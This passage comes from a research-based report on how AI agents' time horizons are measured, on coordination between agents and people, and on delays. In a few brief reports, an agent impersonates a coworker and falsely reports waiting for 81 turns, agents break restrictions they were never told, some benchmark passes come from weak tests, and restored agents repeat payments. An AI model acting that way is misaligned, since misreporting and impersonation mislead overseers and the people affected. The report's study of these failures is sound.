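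The models earned at least a 7 on 60% of the answers, and longer tasks were only slightly harder. With human time *t* in minutes, the fitted curve is

ln(p/(1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 log₁₀(t)

The log odds fall by 0.27 when a task becomes ten times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet on METR's suite, they fall by 0.7 per doubling, or about 2.3 for a tenfold increase, which is more than eight times as steep. The table shows the success rates that the two curves predict.

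| Human time | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR's suite | All models, Mertens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 73% |
| 10 minutes | 86% | 68% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 63% |
| 10 hours | 9% | 57% |

A time horizon makes little sense when the curve is this flat. For the 41 models combined, the formula gives a 50% time horizon of roughly 100 hours and an 80% time horizon of under three seconds. Neither figure would help an employer, because the time people need for one of these tasks barely predicts whether a model will succeed at it.

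The flat curve also produces a misleadingly short doubling time. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to 70%, an increase of 0.44 in the log odds. Each doubling of task length lowers the log odds by only 0.08, so this modest gain counts as more than five doublings in 15 months. Mertens and colleagues reported a doubling time of 2.7 months, shorter than METR's, but they also estimated that the models' failure rate takes 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve.

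Part of the flatness may come from the method. Workers estimated the times, and random errors in those estimates would hide some of the true relationship between task length and difficulty. The models also gave a single written answer, which a worker read and judged, while METR's agents have to produce something that works. A person might need a day to write a long report that a model can draft in one go, but a day of debugging offers many more chances to fail.

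The slope also varied by occupation. In about half of the job families, success fell by 3.5 to 9.7 percentage points for each tenfold increase in task length. In the rest, Mertens and colleagues could not distinguish the slope from zero. Nguyen and Fithian suggest reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially for new benchmarks, and these results support that advice. Anyone quoting a time horizon for legal work or management should first check that success in that field falls as tasks get longer.

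### Messy tasks and code that maintainers would reject

To measure some of what its task suite leaves out, METR listed 16 properties that make real work messy in its first study, such as a changing environment, scarce resources or irreversible mistakes. It gave each of the longer tasks one point for every property the task had. These tasks averaged 3.2 points, and none scored above 8. The researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

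Messier tasks were harder for agents than their length predicted, and each extra point of messiness reduced success by about eight percentage points. This trend may not hold for a task with 12 points, because the suite contains nothing close to that messy. The researchers split the tasks into messier and cleaner halves and found that models had improved at similar rates on both. This suggests that messiness lowers the time horizon without changing the doubling time, at least within the narrow range they could test.

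Scoring has a similar effect. A program can test whether code does what it should, but the people who maintain software also care whether the code is readable, has good tests and documentation, and fits the rest of the project. In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real problems from open-source software. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time, but METR's reviewers found that none of it was ready to add to the project without changes.

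A larger METR study in 2026 asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 AI-written solutions to problems from SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests. Maintainers can be inconsistent, and these four accepted only 68% of the human solutions that the projects had merged, so METR adjusted the rejection rate for this. Unlike human contributors, the agents also could not revise their work in response to comments.

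A shortfall of that size changes a time horizon a lot. Suppose an agent passes the tests on half of its one-hour tasks, and maintainers would merge half of the passing solutions. The agent then produces usable code on 25% of the tasks. To reach 50%, it would have to pass the tests every time, which it may not manage even on tasks of a few minutes.

In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) cite evidence that a substantial share of reported successes on SWE-bench came from weak tests or from answers that had leaked into the training data. They also found that a single pass or fail becomes less informative as tasks get longer. An agent that fails a 20-hour task might have gone wrong in the first ten minutes or in the last ten, and METR's curve treats both failures the same way.

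### METR's open-ended tasks

In November 2026, METR added tasks that a program can't fully score, as well as much longer checkable tasks. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). This moved METR closer to the method of Maynard's maintenance planners, who judged a job's length by comparing it with other jobs. The planners' errors could cancel out over a week of repairs, but METR's may not, because a time horizon near the top of the scale depends on a few long tasks, and the same people might misjudge all of them in the same direction.

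Kinniment and colleagues found that capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly, but models were still weaker at work that called for judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use, and staff scored the proposals. Newsroom America reported that the staff considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

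The models had still improved. METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the best had been "clearly below" it. Presumably a proposal can be competent without being one that METR's staff would spend months building. The count of zero useful proposals is also hard to interpret without knowing how many an outside researcher would have produced under the same conditions.

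These tasks do little to establish a trend, because there are few of them and the scores depend on what METR's staff think a good test looks like. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Engineers had the same difficulty with supervisors, because they could describe a supervisor's day in detail but could not find a unit of output to time. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the tasks as a move towards more creative evaluation and was not surprised that the models fell short.

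### Benchmarks built from paid work

Another approach starts with work that somebody has already paid for. OpenAI's GDPval (2025) covers 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based its tasks on their own jobs. A task might be to produce a legal brief, a nursing care plan or an engineering drawing, and the average task takes a person about seven hours. Other professionals from the same occupation compare a model's work with a human's without knowing which is which.

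The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, consists of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video production and game development. Each includes the client's instructions and the files the freelancer delivered. The projects took people a mean of 29 hours and a median of 11.5. Reviewers decide whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

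Models available in autumn 2025 performed very differently on the two benchmarks. On GDPval, graders judged the best model's work as good as or better than the human's in 47.6% of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably.

The longer projects explain only some of this. Going from 7 hours to 29 is about two doublings, which would reduce a 47.6% success rate to about 18% even if success fell as steeply with task length as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on METR's suite. The type of work probably matters more. Many of the freelance projects involve video, sound or three-dimensional models, which agents handled badly, while GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and slides. GDPval also states each task fully at the start and gives the model one attempt, so it leaves out client feedback on drafts.

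GDPval scores then rose quickly. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 had matched or beaten professionals in 83% of comparisons. The 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index is more than a year old and comes from much weaker agents, so it doesn't measure what agents can do today. It does show how much agents' scores can differ between two collections of real, paid work at the same time. An employer who wants to know whether agents can do a particular job would learn more from results on similar work than from either average.

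### Can a narrow suite track a real trend?

METR's suite would be useful even if it represented only software work. Software is a large industry, and much of AI research consists of writing and testing code, so software work also matters to people who worry that AI will speed up its own development. Factories likewise kept using time study for machine work even though it failed for managers' work.

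The trend also appears in tests that METR did not build. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, an online analysis, used a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems and had language models estimate how long each would take a person. It found that time horizons doubled about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026. The models' estimates could be less accurate for longer tasks, but they are unlikely to share the quirks of METR's baseliners. The messiness analysis also supports the view that the trend extends beyond one kind of task, since models improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner halves of METR's suite.

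However, all of this evidence comes from tasks with automatic scores. It helps rule out that METR happened to choose an unusual set of programming problems, but it doesn't show whether progress on checkable software tasks carries over to the rest of a programmer's work, because training could have raised scores on all of these benchmarks at once. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign them than on tasks in METR's original suite.

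The speed of the trend also depends somewhat on which checkable tasks are in the suite. When METR enlarged the suite in January 2026, the doubling time for models released since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) says the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflected a slightly different trend. The two versions shared many tasks, and nearly all the tasks came from the same few fields.

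A better test would have maintainers judge the work of several generations of agents on the same problems. If the share of solutions they would merge rose as fast as the automatic scores, METR's doubling time would describe progress on usable software reasonably well, even if the time horizons were too long. If it rose more slowly, the chart would overstate the speed of progress even in programming.

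## Coordination with other people and agents

METR's baseliners worked alone, so an hour of human time is an hour of one person's work. Companies do most large projects in teams and measure them in person-hours, the number of people multiplied by the hours each works. A team's hours include a lot of coordination work, meaning the time people spend reaching agreement, handing over tasks, informing each other and waiting for each other. The two units are therefore not interchangeable, and a long time horizon doesn't by itself show that an agent could replace a team.

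### Why person-hours are a poor unit for joint work

Person-hours work well for measuring tasks like drilling pins, where workers don't need to communicate. At the standard rate of 154 pins an hour, two workers make 308 an hour and three make 462. Brooks (1975), who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* that software is different. He wrote that a project's cost depends on the number of people times the number of months, but its progress does not, so he called the man-month "a dangerous and deceptive myth" as a measure of a job's size.

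Extra people cannot speed up some work at all. Brooks's example was pregnancy, which takes nine months however many women a manager assigns to it, and he thought debugging was often similar because each step depends on the last. Extra people can speed up other work, but they need training and they have to talk to one another. The cost of training grows in proportion to the number of people. Communication can grow faster, because *n* people form

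n(n − 1)/2

pairs. Three people have 3 possible lines of communication, and ten people have 45.

Suppose everyone on a team of n people works 40 hours a week, and each pair needs to talk for half an hour a week. Each person belongs to n − 1 pairs, so the team has n × (40 − 0.5(n − 1)) hours left for other work. Three people have 117 hours left out of 120, and ten have 355 out of 400. The total peaks at about 40 people and then falls, so a team of 60 would get no more done than a team of 21.

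Brooks also gave the example of a late project. Three people have four months to do a job estimated at 12 person-months, but the first month's work takes them two months. If only that part of the estimate was wrong, nine person-months of work remain with two months to go, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the next month training them while the other two keep working. At the end of that month, seven person-months of work remain and five people have one month to do it, so the project will still be late. Brooks summed this up as "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which he admitted was an outrageous oversimplification.

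Real teams don't use every possible line of communication. If ten people communicate only with a team leader, they need nine or ten lines instead of 45. The formula describes the worst case, in which everyone's work depends on everyone else's.

The same problem makes it hard to define the human time of a team project. Ten people working for one month put in about 1,670 hours. One person with all their skills might need far fewer because they wouldn't need meetings, while one of the ten working alone might need far more because they would have to learn what the other nine already know. METR avoids the question by using only tasks that one person can do, so when it projects a time horizon of one month, it means a month of work that a person could do alone.

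### The work that joins tasks together

In *The Articulation of Project Work*, the sociologist Anselm Strauss (1988) called the effort of fitting people's tasks together articulation work. He argued that even a task one person carries out usually needs some interaction before and after, to connect it with the tasks it depends on and those that depend on it. Everyone in a project does some of this work, but much of it goes unnoticed. Strauss described the secretaries on research projects as its unsung heroes.

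He took one of his examples from the sociologist Leigh Star's study of an AI research group. Researchers there would carve out a problem, work on it alone and then "restore" it to the main project. The last stage could be difficult because the leader had left the project's direction open, and each returning piece of work helped to set it. METR's tasks resemble the middle stage, because METR has already carved out the problem and nobody has to fit the answer into a larger project.

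Coordination also involves more than passing on information. Strauss's list included persuading, teaching and negotiating, as well as manipulation and threats. A programmer who needs another team to change its software may know exactly what to ask for and still have to convince them.

Written procedures leave out much of this effort. Suchman (1983), in *Office Procedure as Practical Action*, studied an accounting office and concluded that designers of office systems recognised the importance of procedures but tended to ignore the work of carrying them out. Her later report for Xerox, *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), argued that instructions cannot settle in advance what they will mean in every situation, so people work that out from the circumstances. Someone who knows what a colleague will do with a file can follow an instruction to "use the usual format", but a baseliner who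 has never met the colleague cannot, so METR has to write its instructions for people without that knowledge.

The share of a working week that coordination takes is hard to estimate because it is mixed up with other activities. Brooks's rule of thumb for scheduling software projects gave a third of the time to planning, a sixth to coding, a quarter to testing components and a quarter to testing the whole system. Planning includes agreeing on what each part should do, and system testing includes finding out where the parts don't fit. Those two stages take 58% of the schedule, but only some of that is coordination. The rule also describes large software projects of half a century ago and divides up the project schedule rather than people's working hours, so it gives little idea of how long an office worker today spends in meetings. It does suggest that writing code was a small part of producing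 software long before agents could do it.

### What a self-contained task leaves out

In METR's January 2026 note, Thomas Kwa pointed out that none of the suite's self-contained tasks involved a back-and-forth exchange with a person, although most projects that take people months require collaboration.

Short tasks can also depend on other people, as in Epoch AI's 2025 example of email. Most emails take a person much less than an hour, and AI models could already write fluent ones, yet people still wrote their own. To answer a message about a possible job, a model would need information about whether the recipient wanted the job and when they were free. To follow up on a conversation about a project, it would need a record of what the two people had said. Calendar access is easy to provide, but recording everyone's conversations would raise privacy and security problems.

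In the same article, Epoch AI called it absurd to conclude that an AI model could do everything if it could do every one-second task. Any large job consists of tiny steps, but Epoch AI argued that splitting it up makes each piece depend on the context of the others. Someone has to supply that context and work out which piece caused a failure.

Kwa asked what it would mean for an agent to have a time horizon of three years. It might mean that the agent could replace a person on a three-year project with the usual amount of feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole project with no feedback. He thought there was no right answer, since METR had no tasks it could use to distinguish the two.

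An employee who meets a manager once a week during a three-year project gets well over a hundred chances to correct course and seldom works for more than 40 hours between them. An agent given the same feedback would need to remember the project for three years, but it would have to stay on track by itself for only a week at a time. Without feedback, it would have to stay on track by itself for all three years. Hardly any employee does that, so METR would struggle to find baseliners to compare it with.

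### A 40-hour feature

Suppose a developer at a software company spends 40 hours on a feature that lets customers download all their invoices at once. Before writing any code, the developer asks the sales staff what customers want, notices that "all" could include cancelled invoices, and asks the finance team to decide whether it should. A colleague then reviews the code and worries that large downloads will slow the database, so they discuss it and the developer makes changes. Finally, the developer agrees a release date with the team that runs the servers, tells the support staff, and watches for problems.

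| Part of the work | Developer's hours | Hours a suite like METR's would count |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying requirements | 8 | 0 |
| Coding and testing | 18 | 18 |
| Review | 8 | 0 to 3 |
| Release | 6 | 0 to 1 |
| Total | 40 | 18 to 22 |

The 18 hours of coding and testing would make a good test task once someone had written down the answer about cancelled invoices. With some effort, a test builder could also turn the reviewer's comments into a list of changes (three hours) and the release into a script to run (one hour). The test would still leave out the conversations that produced the comments and the release date. It would also leave out the time that the reviewer, the finance team and everyone else spent, which the 40 hours don't include either.

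A manager who treats this feature as a 40-hour task overestimates the time horizon an agent needs for the coding, which is about 18 hours if a 50% chance of success is enough. The manager also underestimates the rest of the task, because even a 40-hour time horizon would not be evidence that an agent could find out what to do about cancelled invoices.

### Agents that have to ask

Researchers have started to test the coordination that task completion times leave out by removing information from tasks. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) gave agents vague descriptions of software problems. The models had trouble telling vague instructions from complete ones, but when they interacted with a user, they obtained important information and performed up to 74% better than without interaction.

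Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, made the gaps harder to spot. They removed or obscured about four necessary pieces of information in each of 300 software and database tasks. Agents usually had to start work before they could notice that something was missing. They could then question a simulated colleague, a language model that answered only if the question was about one of the gaps. The table shows how often each model succeeded at least once in three attempts.

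| Agent's model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Software tasks, full information | Software tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The test is severe because an agent has to fill every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 80% chance of noticing each gap would find all four in only 41% of tasks. The actual agents noticed far fewer, and on the software tasks none resolved more than 37% of the gaps. This weakness may not last, because Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and its success rate rose even on the kind of task it had not trained on.

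Newer models had similar trouble in *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which ran 48 short tasks more than 20,000 times. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with full instructions but in 12.5% when the instructions left out the goal. When instructions were incomplete or ambiguous, agents asked a question in about one in ten runs with three of the four programs that connected the models to their tools, and in about one in four with the other program.

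Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment, so Huang and colleagues estimated what the success rate would have been if every agent that asked had then done as well as it did with complete instructions. The rate for tasks without a stated goal would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6%, about half the rate with complete instructions.

When the instructions left out a restriction, such as which files were off limits, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks and broke the restriction in every task they finished. Counting this against the agents is partly unfair because they were never told the rule, but an employee would often know it from working there, or would check before opening a protected file. An automatic test that looked only at the finished work would have passed these runs.

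### Agents working in teams

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) asked two agents to each add one feature to the same software. The features were compatible but touched overlapping code. Each agent worked on a separate copy and could message the other. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in about 25% of cases, roughly half as often as a single agent assigned both features.

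The agents spent up to 20% of their steps communicating, which reduced the number of clashing edits but didn't make the combined software work more often. One pair agreed on which lines each would edit but never discussed what values their code should use. When Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed attempts, the most common cause (42%) was that one agent had clearly explained its plans and the other had acted as if it hadn't.

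In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each extra agent brought an extra feature, some decline was inevitable because more parts had to work. Two parts that each work 83% of the time will both work 69% of the time, and four will all work 47% of the time. The measured decline was steeper, which suggests that difficulty coordinating also reduced success. But *CooperBench* used models from 2025, and the gap may have narrowed since. In *CoCoBench* (2026), a benchmark of simulated physical tasks, average success fell only from 48.8% with two agents to 43.1% with four, and the strongest models declined less than the weak ones.

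Tests of single agents would miss these failures. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) points out that each agent's work can look correct when checked on its own, and the faults appear only when the pieces are combined.

Destefanis and Aste (2026), in *When Agents Coordinate*, tested Brooks's formula almost directly. They recorded every message in 1,902 runs with teams of up to 16 agents. On a task where each agent held part of a specification, two agents exchanged about 6 messages, four exchanged 29 and eight exchanged 71. On a task that passed through a chain of steps, the number of messages grew almost with the square of team size. Most pairs made contact early, though, and many exchanged few messages afterwards, so Brooks's formula described the teams' initial contact better than their later work. On a longer chain, the number of messages stopped growing between 8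 and 16 agents because agents began to address the whole team at once.

Teams sometimes exchanged few messages and still failed to coordinate. On one eight-step calculation, teams of two and four agents got the right answer in nine runs out of ten, but teams of eight, with one step each, failed all ten times. The eight-agent teams discussed rounding in every run but never settled whether to round at every step or only at the end. In the four-agent teams, the two steps affected by this choice belonged to the same agent, so there was nothing to negotiate.

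Larger teams can also use more computing. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of 1 to 32 agents build web applications and counted tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Total tokens rose as teams grew, whereas the total would have stayed the same if the agents had simply divided up a fixed amount of work. Tokens per agent were lowest at around eight agents, but this measure ignores quality and speed, so eight isn't necessarily the best team size.

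Teams do help with some work. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) gave single agents and teams the same computing budget. The best team arrangement improved performance by 80.8% on financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions. On a planning task where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Brooks's distinction between work that people can divide and work they can't also seems to apply to agents.

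How a team is organised can matter as much as its size. In *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen*, Ren, Bai and colleagues (2026) had agents build ten web applications under ten team arrangements. Changing only the arrangement could move the score by more than 30 points out of 100. Passing the work along a fixed sequence of specialists did best overall, and heavy supervision by a manager lowered quality. There were exceptions. For example, one of the weaker models got its best score on a messaging application under a project manager. A time horizon for "an agent team" would therefore have to specify how the team was organised.

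### Could agents make coordination unnecessary?

People divide up work partly because nobody has the time or knowledge to do everything. An agent that can design, program and test needs to hand over less work. If one agent replaced a team of ten, the 45 possible lines of communication inside the team would disappear, and a manager would deal only with the agent. On this view, a suite of solo tasks leaves out coordination work that agents won't need to do.

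The experiments support part of this argument. In *CooperBench*, one agent given both features did about twice as well as two agents given one each, and the rounding problem disappeared when one agent handled both steps. Kim and colleagues attribute the advantage to memory. A single agent can draw on everything it has seen, while members of a team have to compress what they know into messages and lose some of it.

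Copies of an agent may not be able to work together as if they were a single agent. Paired agents in *CooperBench* could misjudge each other's plans even when they ran on the same model, because each had seen different things since starting work, so copies need some way to share what they learn.

Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *AECP* that teams relying on ordinary messages used 26.8% of their tokens repeatedly exploring the same material and another 22.2% repairing parts that did not fit together. The researchers then had agents record findings and agreements in a fixed format. The software running the agents delivered each finding to any agent that opened the relevant code and checked finished work against the agreements. These teams passed 28.2% more tests than teams using ordinary messages and 10.6% more than a single agent. Destefanis and Aste found that making agents coordinate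 through shared files cut the text they produced by about 42% in teams of eight on the shared specification, but increased it by 10% on the chain of steps, where agents were already passing their work through files.

These results all come from benchmarks and concern coordination between agents. None of the experiments measured whether a company holds fewer meetings when it gives a whole feature to one agent. In the invoice example, an agent could plausibly save much of the eight hours of review by having another copy check its work, although somebody would have to instruct and check the agents. The eight hours spent on requirements would be harder to save, because the answer about cancelled invoices depends on what the finance team will accept.

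Destefanis and Aste included a small version of this problem, in which they gave two agents contradictory rules about whether an order for zero items was valid. The hidden tests accepted only one of the rules. Teams of two with no appointed coordinator failed 37% of the time. By sharing all their information, the agents could have discovered that they disagreed, but not which rule the customer wanted.

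## Interruptions, waiting and allowances

A worker at normal pace on the job with a normal time of 13.2 minutes could finish 36 pieces in an eight-hour shift only by never stopping. People go to the toilet, get tired and run out of material, so industrial engineers add an allowance to the normal time. METR adds no such allowance to its human times. Measuring difficulty doesn't require one, but predicting when work will be finished requires accounting for the hours when nobody is working on it.

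### What factories allowed for

The best-known figures for allowances come from *Introduction to Work Study*, a manual that the International Labour Organization (ILO) first published in 1957. Its example table gives every worker a basic allowance for personal needs and fatigue, then adds more for whatever makes the job tiring. Some of its figures for men are listed below; women got 7% for personal needs.

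| Reason | Share of normal time |
|---|---|
| Personal needs | 5% |
| Basic fatigue | 4% |
| Standing | 2% |
| Loud intermittent noise | 2% |
| Highly monotonous work | 4% |
| Very complex mental work | 8% |

A man standing at a noisy machine would get a 13% allowance. The manual also lets the analyst add a contingency allowance of up to 5% for small, unavoidable delays. With the full 5%, the total allowance is 18%, and the 13.2-minute job has a standard time of 15.6 minutes. A man doing very complex mental work at a desk would get 17% before contingencies, which would raise the 56 minutes for munge_data to about 66.

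These percentages look more exact than they are. The ILO took its example tables from consulting firms and never adopted a standard, and its manual describes allowances as probably the most controversial part of work study. Nobody could measure fatigue as a percentage of working time, so unions bargained over allowances much as they bargained over wages. In the American car industry, they negotiated relief time in minutes per shift. The manual also warns analysts not to use allowances to cover whatever they missed during the timing.

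Some companies set allowances without measuring how long staff rest or wait. *Study on Standardizing Working Time* (2024) used an allowance of 12.5% in its standards for stocking shelves at a shop in Bandung, Indonesia. The figure came from an interview with a supervisor, who said that staff had a one-hour break in an eight-hour shift (60/480 minutes). This is the scheduled break, and staff might have rested or waited for much more or much less time.

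### Estimating delay from random observations

Delay is easier to measure than fatigue, because an observer can see whether a machine is running. Tippett, the statistician who introduced work sampling, wanted to know what share of the time looms in cotton mills stood idle. Watching every loom all day would have cost too much, so he had observers walk through the weaving shed and note at a glance which looms had stopped. He called this the snap-reading method. American engineers later called it a ratio-delay study because they used it mainly to set delay allowances.

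If delays really take a share p of the time, the share found in n independent observations has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). The 95% margin of error, e, is 1.96 times as large. Solving for n gives the number of observations needed:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/e²

Suppose a company guesses that delays take 20% of the shift and wants to measure that share to within three percentage points. It needs 3.84 × 0.2 × 0.8/0.03², or about 683 observations. An observer who makes five rounds a day and passes 14 workers on each round could collect them in two working weeks. Halving the margin to 1.5 points would take four times as many observations.

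If the study finds 20%, the 13.2-minute job needs 13.2/0.8 = 16.5 minutes of the shift, before any allowance for rest. With the margin of three points, the true figure is between 15.9 and 17.1 minutes.

The formula assumes that each observation is independent, but 14 workers seen on the same round may all be waiting for the same broken conveyor. In that case, 683 observations give a less precise estimate than the formula implies. Sampling removes much of the guesswork about how long people are idle, but the observer still has to judge why. A man beside a stopped machine may be waiting for a mechanic or avoiding work, and only the wait for a mechanic qualifies for an allowance.

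### Interrupted work in offices

Office workers often switch between tasks. Victor González and Gloria Mark, of the University of California, Irvine, observed staff at a financial firm and timed their activities. In *Constant, Constant, Multi-tasking Craziness* (2004), they reported that people spent about three minutes on an activity before switching to another. Many of those switches were between parts of the same project, such as from a spreadsheet to a phone call about it. When González and Mark grouped activities by project, they found that people still changed projects about every 12 minutes.

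A follow-up study of 24 people, *No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, González and Harris, 2005), found that 57% of these stretches of work ended in an interruption. People usually returned to the interrupted work the same day, after an average of about 25 minutes. Popular articles often cite this figure, or a similar one of 23 minutes, as the time a person needs to regain concentration. But people spent most of the gap on other work, typically two other projects, so the employer did not lose 25 minutes each time.

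Interruptions can make people faster. *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008) reports a laboratory experiment in which people answered a set of emails with or without interruptions. The interrupted group took about a tenth less time, not counting the interruptions, with no measurable loss of quality. They also wrote less and reported more stress and frustration. The session was short, so the experiment doesn't show whether they could have kept up this pace for a week.

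Interruptions may disrupt programming more, because a programmer has to hold a lot in mind. Chris Parnin and Spencer Rugaber examined 10,000 recorded programming sessions and found that programmers started editing within a minute of returning to work in only about 10% of them. Usually they first looked around the code to remember what they had been doing. This adds to the time spent working on the task, whereas the 25 minutes in Mark's study mainly delay its completion.

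### What the clock counts in AI test suites

Builders of AI test suites mostly try to count only the time people spend working on the task. *Human Agent*, a tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute for timing people on agent tasks, has commands to pause and restart the clock, so breaks need not count. *OSWORLD 2.0* reports its human times as hours of "active operation". *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, limited its baseliners to five hours per challenge, had them report their own times and told them that their pay would not depend on the answer.

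METR asks baseliners to finish as quickly as possible. Interruptions that made someone give up don't affect the human time, because Kwa and colleagues dropped failed attempts. Rest during a successful attempt would matter only if it was included in the recorded time, and even then the effect would be small. If eight-hour attempts included an hour of rest and one-hour attempts included none, a measured rise in an agent's time horizon from one hour to eight would really be a rise from one hour to seven, and a measured doubling time of four months would be about 4.3 months.

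Waiting for a computer is harder to classify. In one RE-Bench task, people have eight hours to speed up a script that trains a language model, and they have to run the script to find out whether a change has helped. RE-Bench uses elapsed time (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*), so the waiting counts.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a task of the same kind but allowed eight hours of "active human time". Participants worked with one of two Anthropic models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 active hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. If both groups had also spent four hours away from their desks while scripts ran (an invented figure), the elapsed times would have been 8.4 and 12 hours, and the speed-up only 1.4. The first ratio is more useful to a company paying for researchers'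 time, and the second to one working to a deadline.

At work, a task's elapsed time can be far longer than the time spent working on it. Suppose an analyst starts on munge_data at 2 p.m. and emails the supplier 20 minutes later to ask what a column means. The reply arrives at 10 the next morning, and the analyst finishes at 10:36. The task has taken 56 minutes of work but more than 20 hours of elapsed time. In METR's version, the example files contain everything a baseliner needs, so working time and elapsed time are nearly the same.

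### What an allowance for an agent would contain

An agent needs no rest or meals, so its allowance would consist almost entirely of delay. Engineers wouldn't need Tippett's method to measure it, because the software that runs an agent can log the time of every action. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util*, a code library for testing agents, already calculates an agent's working time as the elapsed time minus known waits, such as a pause before retrying when a model provider limits requests. According to its documentation, this can undercount working time, because one part of an agent may be working while another waits.

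Approval requests are probably the most familiar delay. Companies often require an agent to get permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Suppose an agent needs 12 minutes of running time for munge_data but stops six times for approval. The user takes ten minutes to respond each time, including one minute spent reading the request.

| Clock | Time |
|---|---|
| Agent's running time | 12 minutes |
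| User's attention | 6 minutes |
| Elapsed time | 72 minutes |
| Human time of the task | 56 minutes |

The agent works almost five times as fast as a baseliner but finishes later because it has to wait for approvals. Doubling its speed would save 6 minutes, while removing half the approvals would save 30 minutes.

As users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, gain experience, they more often let it proceed without approving each action, but they also interrupt it more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users interrupted 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. A turn is a stretch of work before the agent stops or the user steps in, and Latent Space, a newsletter, quoted Anthropic's finding that the median turn lasts about 45 seconds. Experienced users apparently replace many small approvals with occasional corrections, which should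 mean the agent waits less, but someone still has to watch it.

Questions cause the same kind of delay. According to Scale Labs, the average HiL-Bench task has 3.8 gaps in its information, so a real colleague who took half an hour to answer each question would add almost two hours to the task.

Broken tools also cause delays. METR's evaluations consist of about 1,000 agent runs, which should in theory take about a day. METR needs at least one to two weeks because infrastructure breaks, faulty tasks need fixing and people have to review suspicious results. Part of that time goes on setting up a new model, but the total is still many times the running time, and the ILO's 5% allowance for contingencies would cover little of the difference.

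Failures of this kind can show up as wrong answers instead of delays. Wang and colleagues searched the records of 58 failed runs by one older multi-agent system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had cut off the agent in charge, and the surrounding software had then returned a final answer that no agent had written. A manager who looked only at the output wouldn't know that the work had stopped partway.

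Agents differ most from people in how they resume work after an interruption. An agent can reload its notes in seconds, while a programmer has to read the code again. However, the notes may be wrong, and reloading them doesn't undo changes the agent has already made elsewhere. Wang and colleagues cite work showing that agents restored from a saved state can repeat actions they had already completed, including payments. An ordinary program avoids paying twice by resending the same request with the same identifying key, so that the bank can discard the duplicate. An agent writes its request again from scratch, and the new version may not match the old key. Of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues had an AI model read closely, returning the agent to its earlier state would have been enough to fix only 35.

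Factory allowances assume that the worker will eventually finish. If a drill operator waits ten minutes for steel, the pins are finished ten minutes late, but an agent that waits may never recover. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had to ask Alex Turner, a coworker in a simulated company, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Adding a percentage to the human time would not make the agent finish, so such delays should be counted in its success rate.

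### Tests in which the task changes midway

METR's original tasks were of little use for studying this problem, because most took place in static environments, where hardly anything changes unless the agent changes it. Several newer tests change the task while the agent is working.

*OSWORLD 2.0* sends agents new emails and chat messages partway through some of its tasks. In the expense claim, for example, an email changes what the agent has to submit. *OSWORLD 2.0* lists agents' failure to notice such information among the main reasons they failed tasks. Agents also spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. But the paper did not run the same tasks without the messages, so its low completion rates don't measure how much the changes hurt performance.

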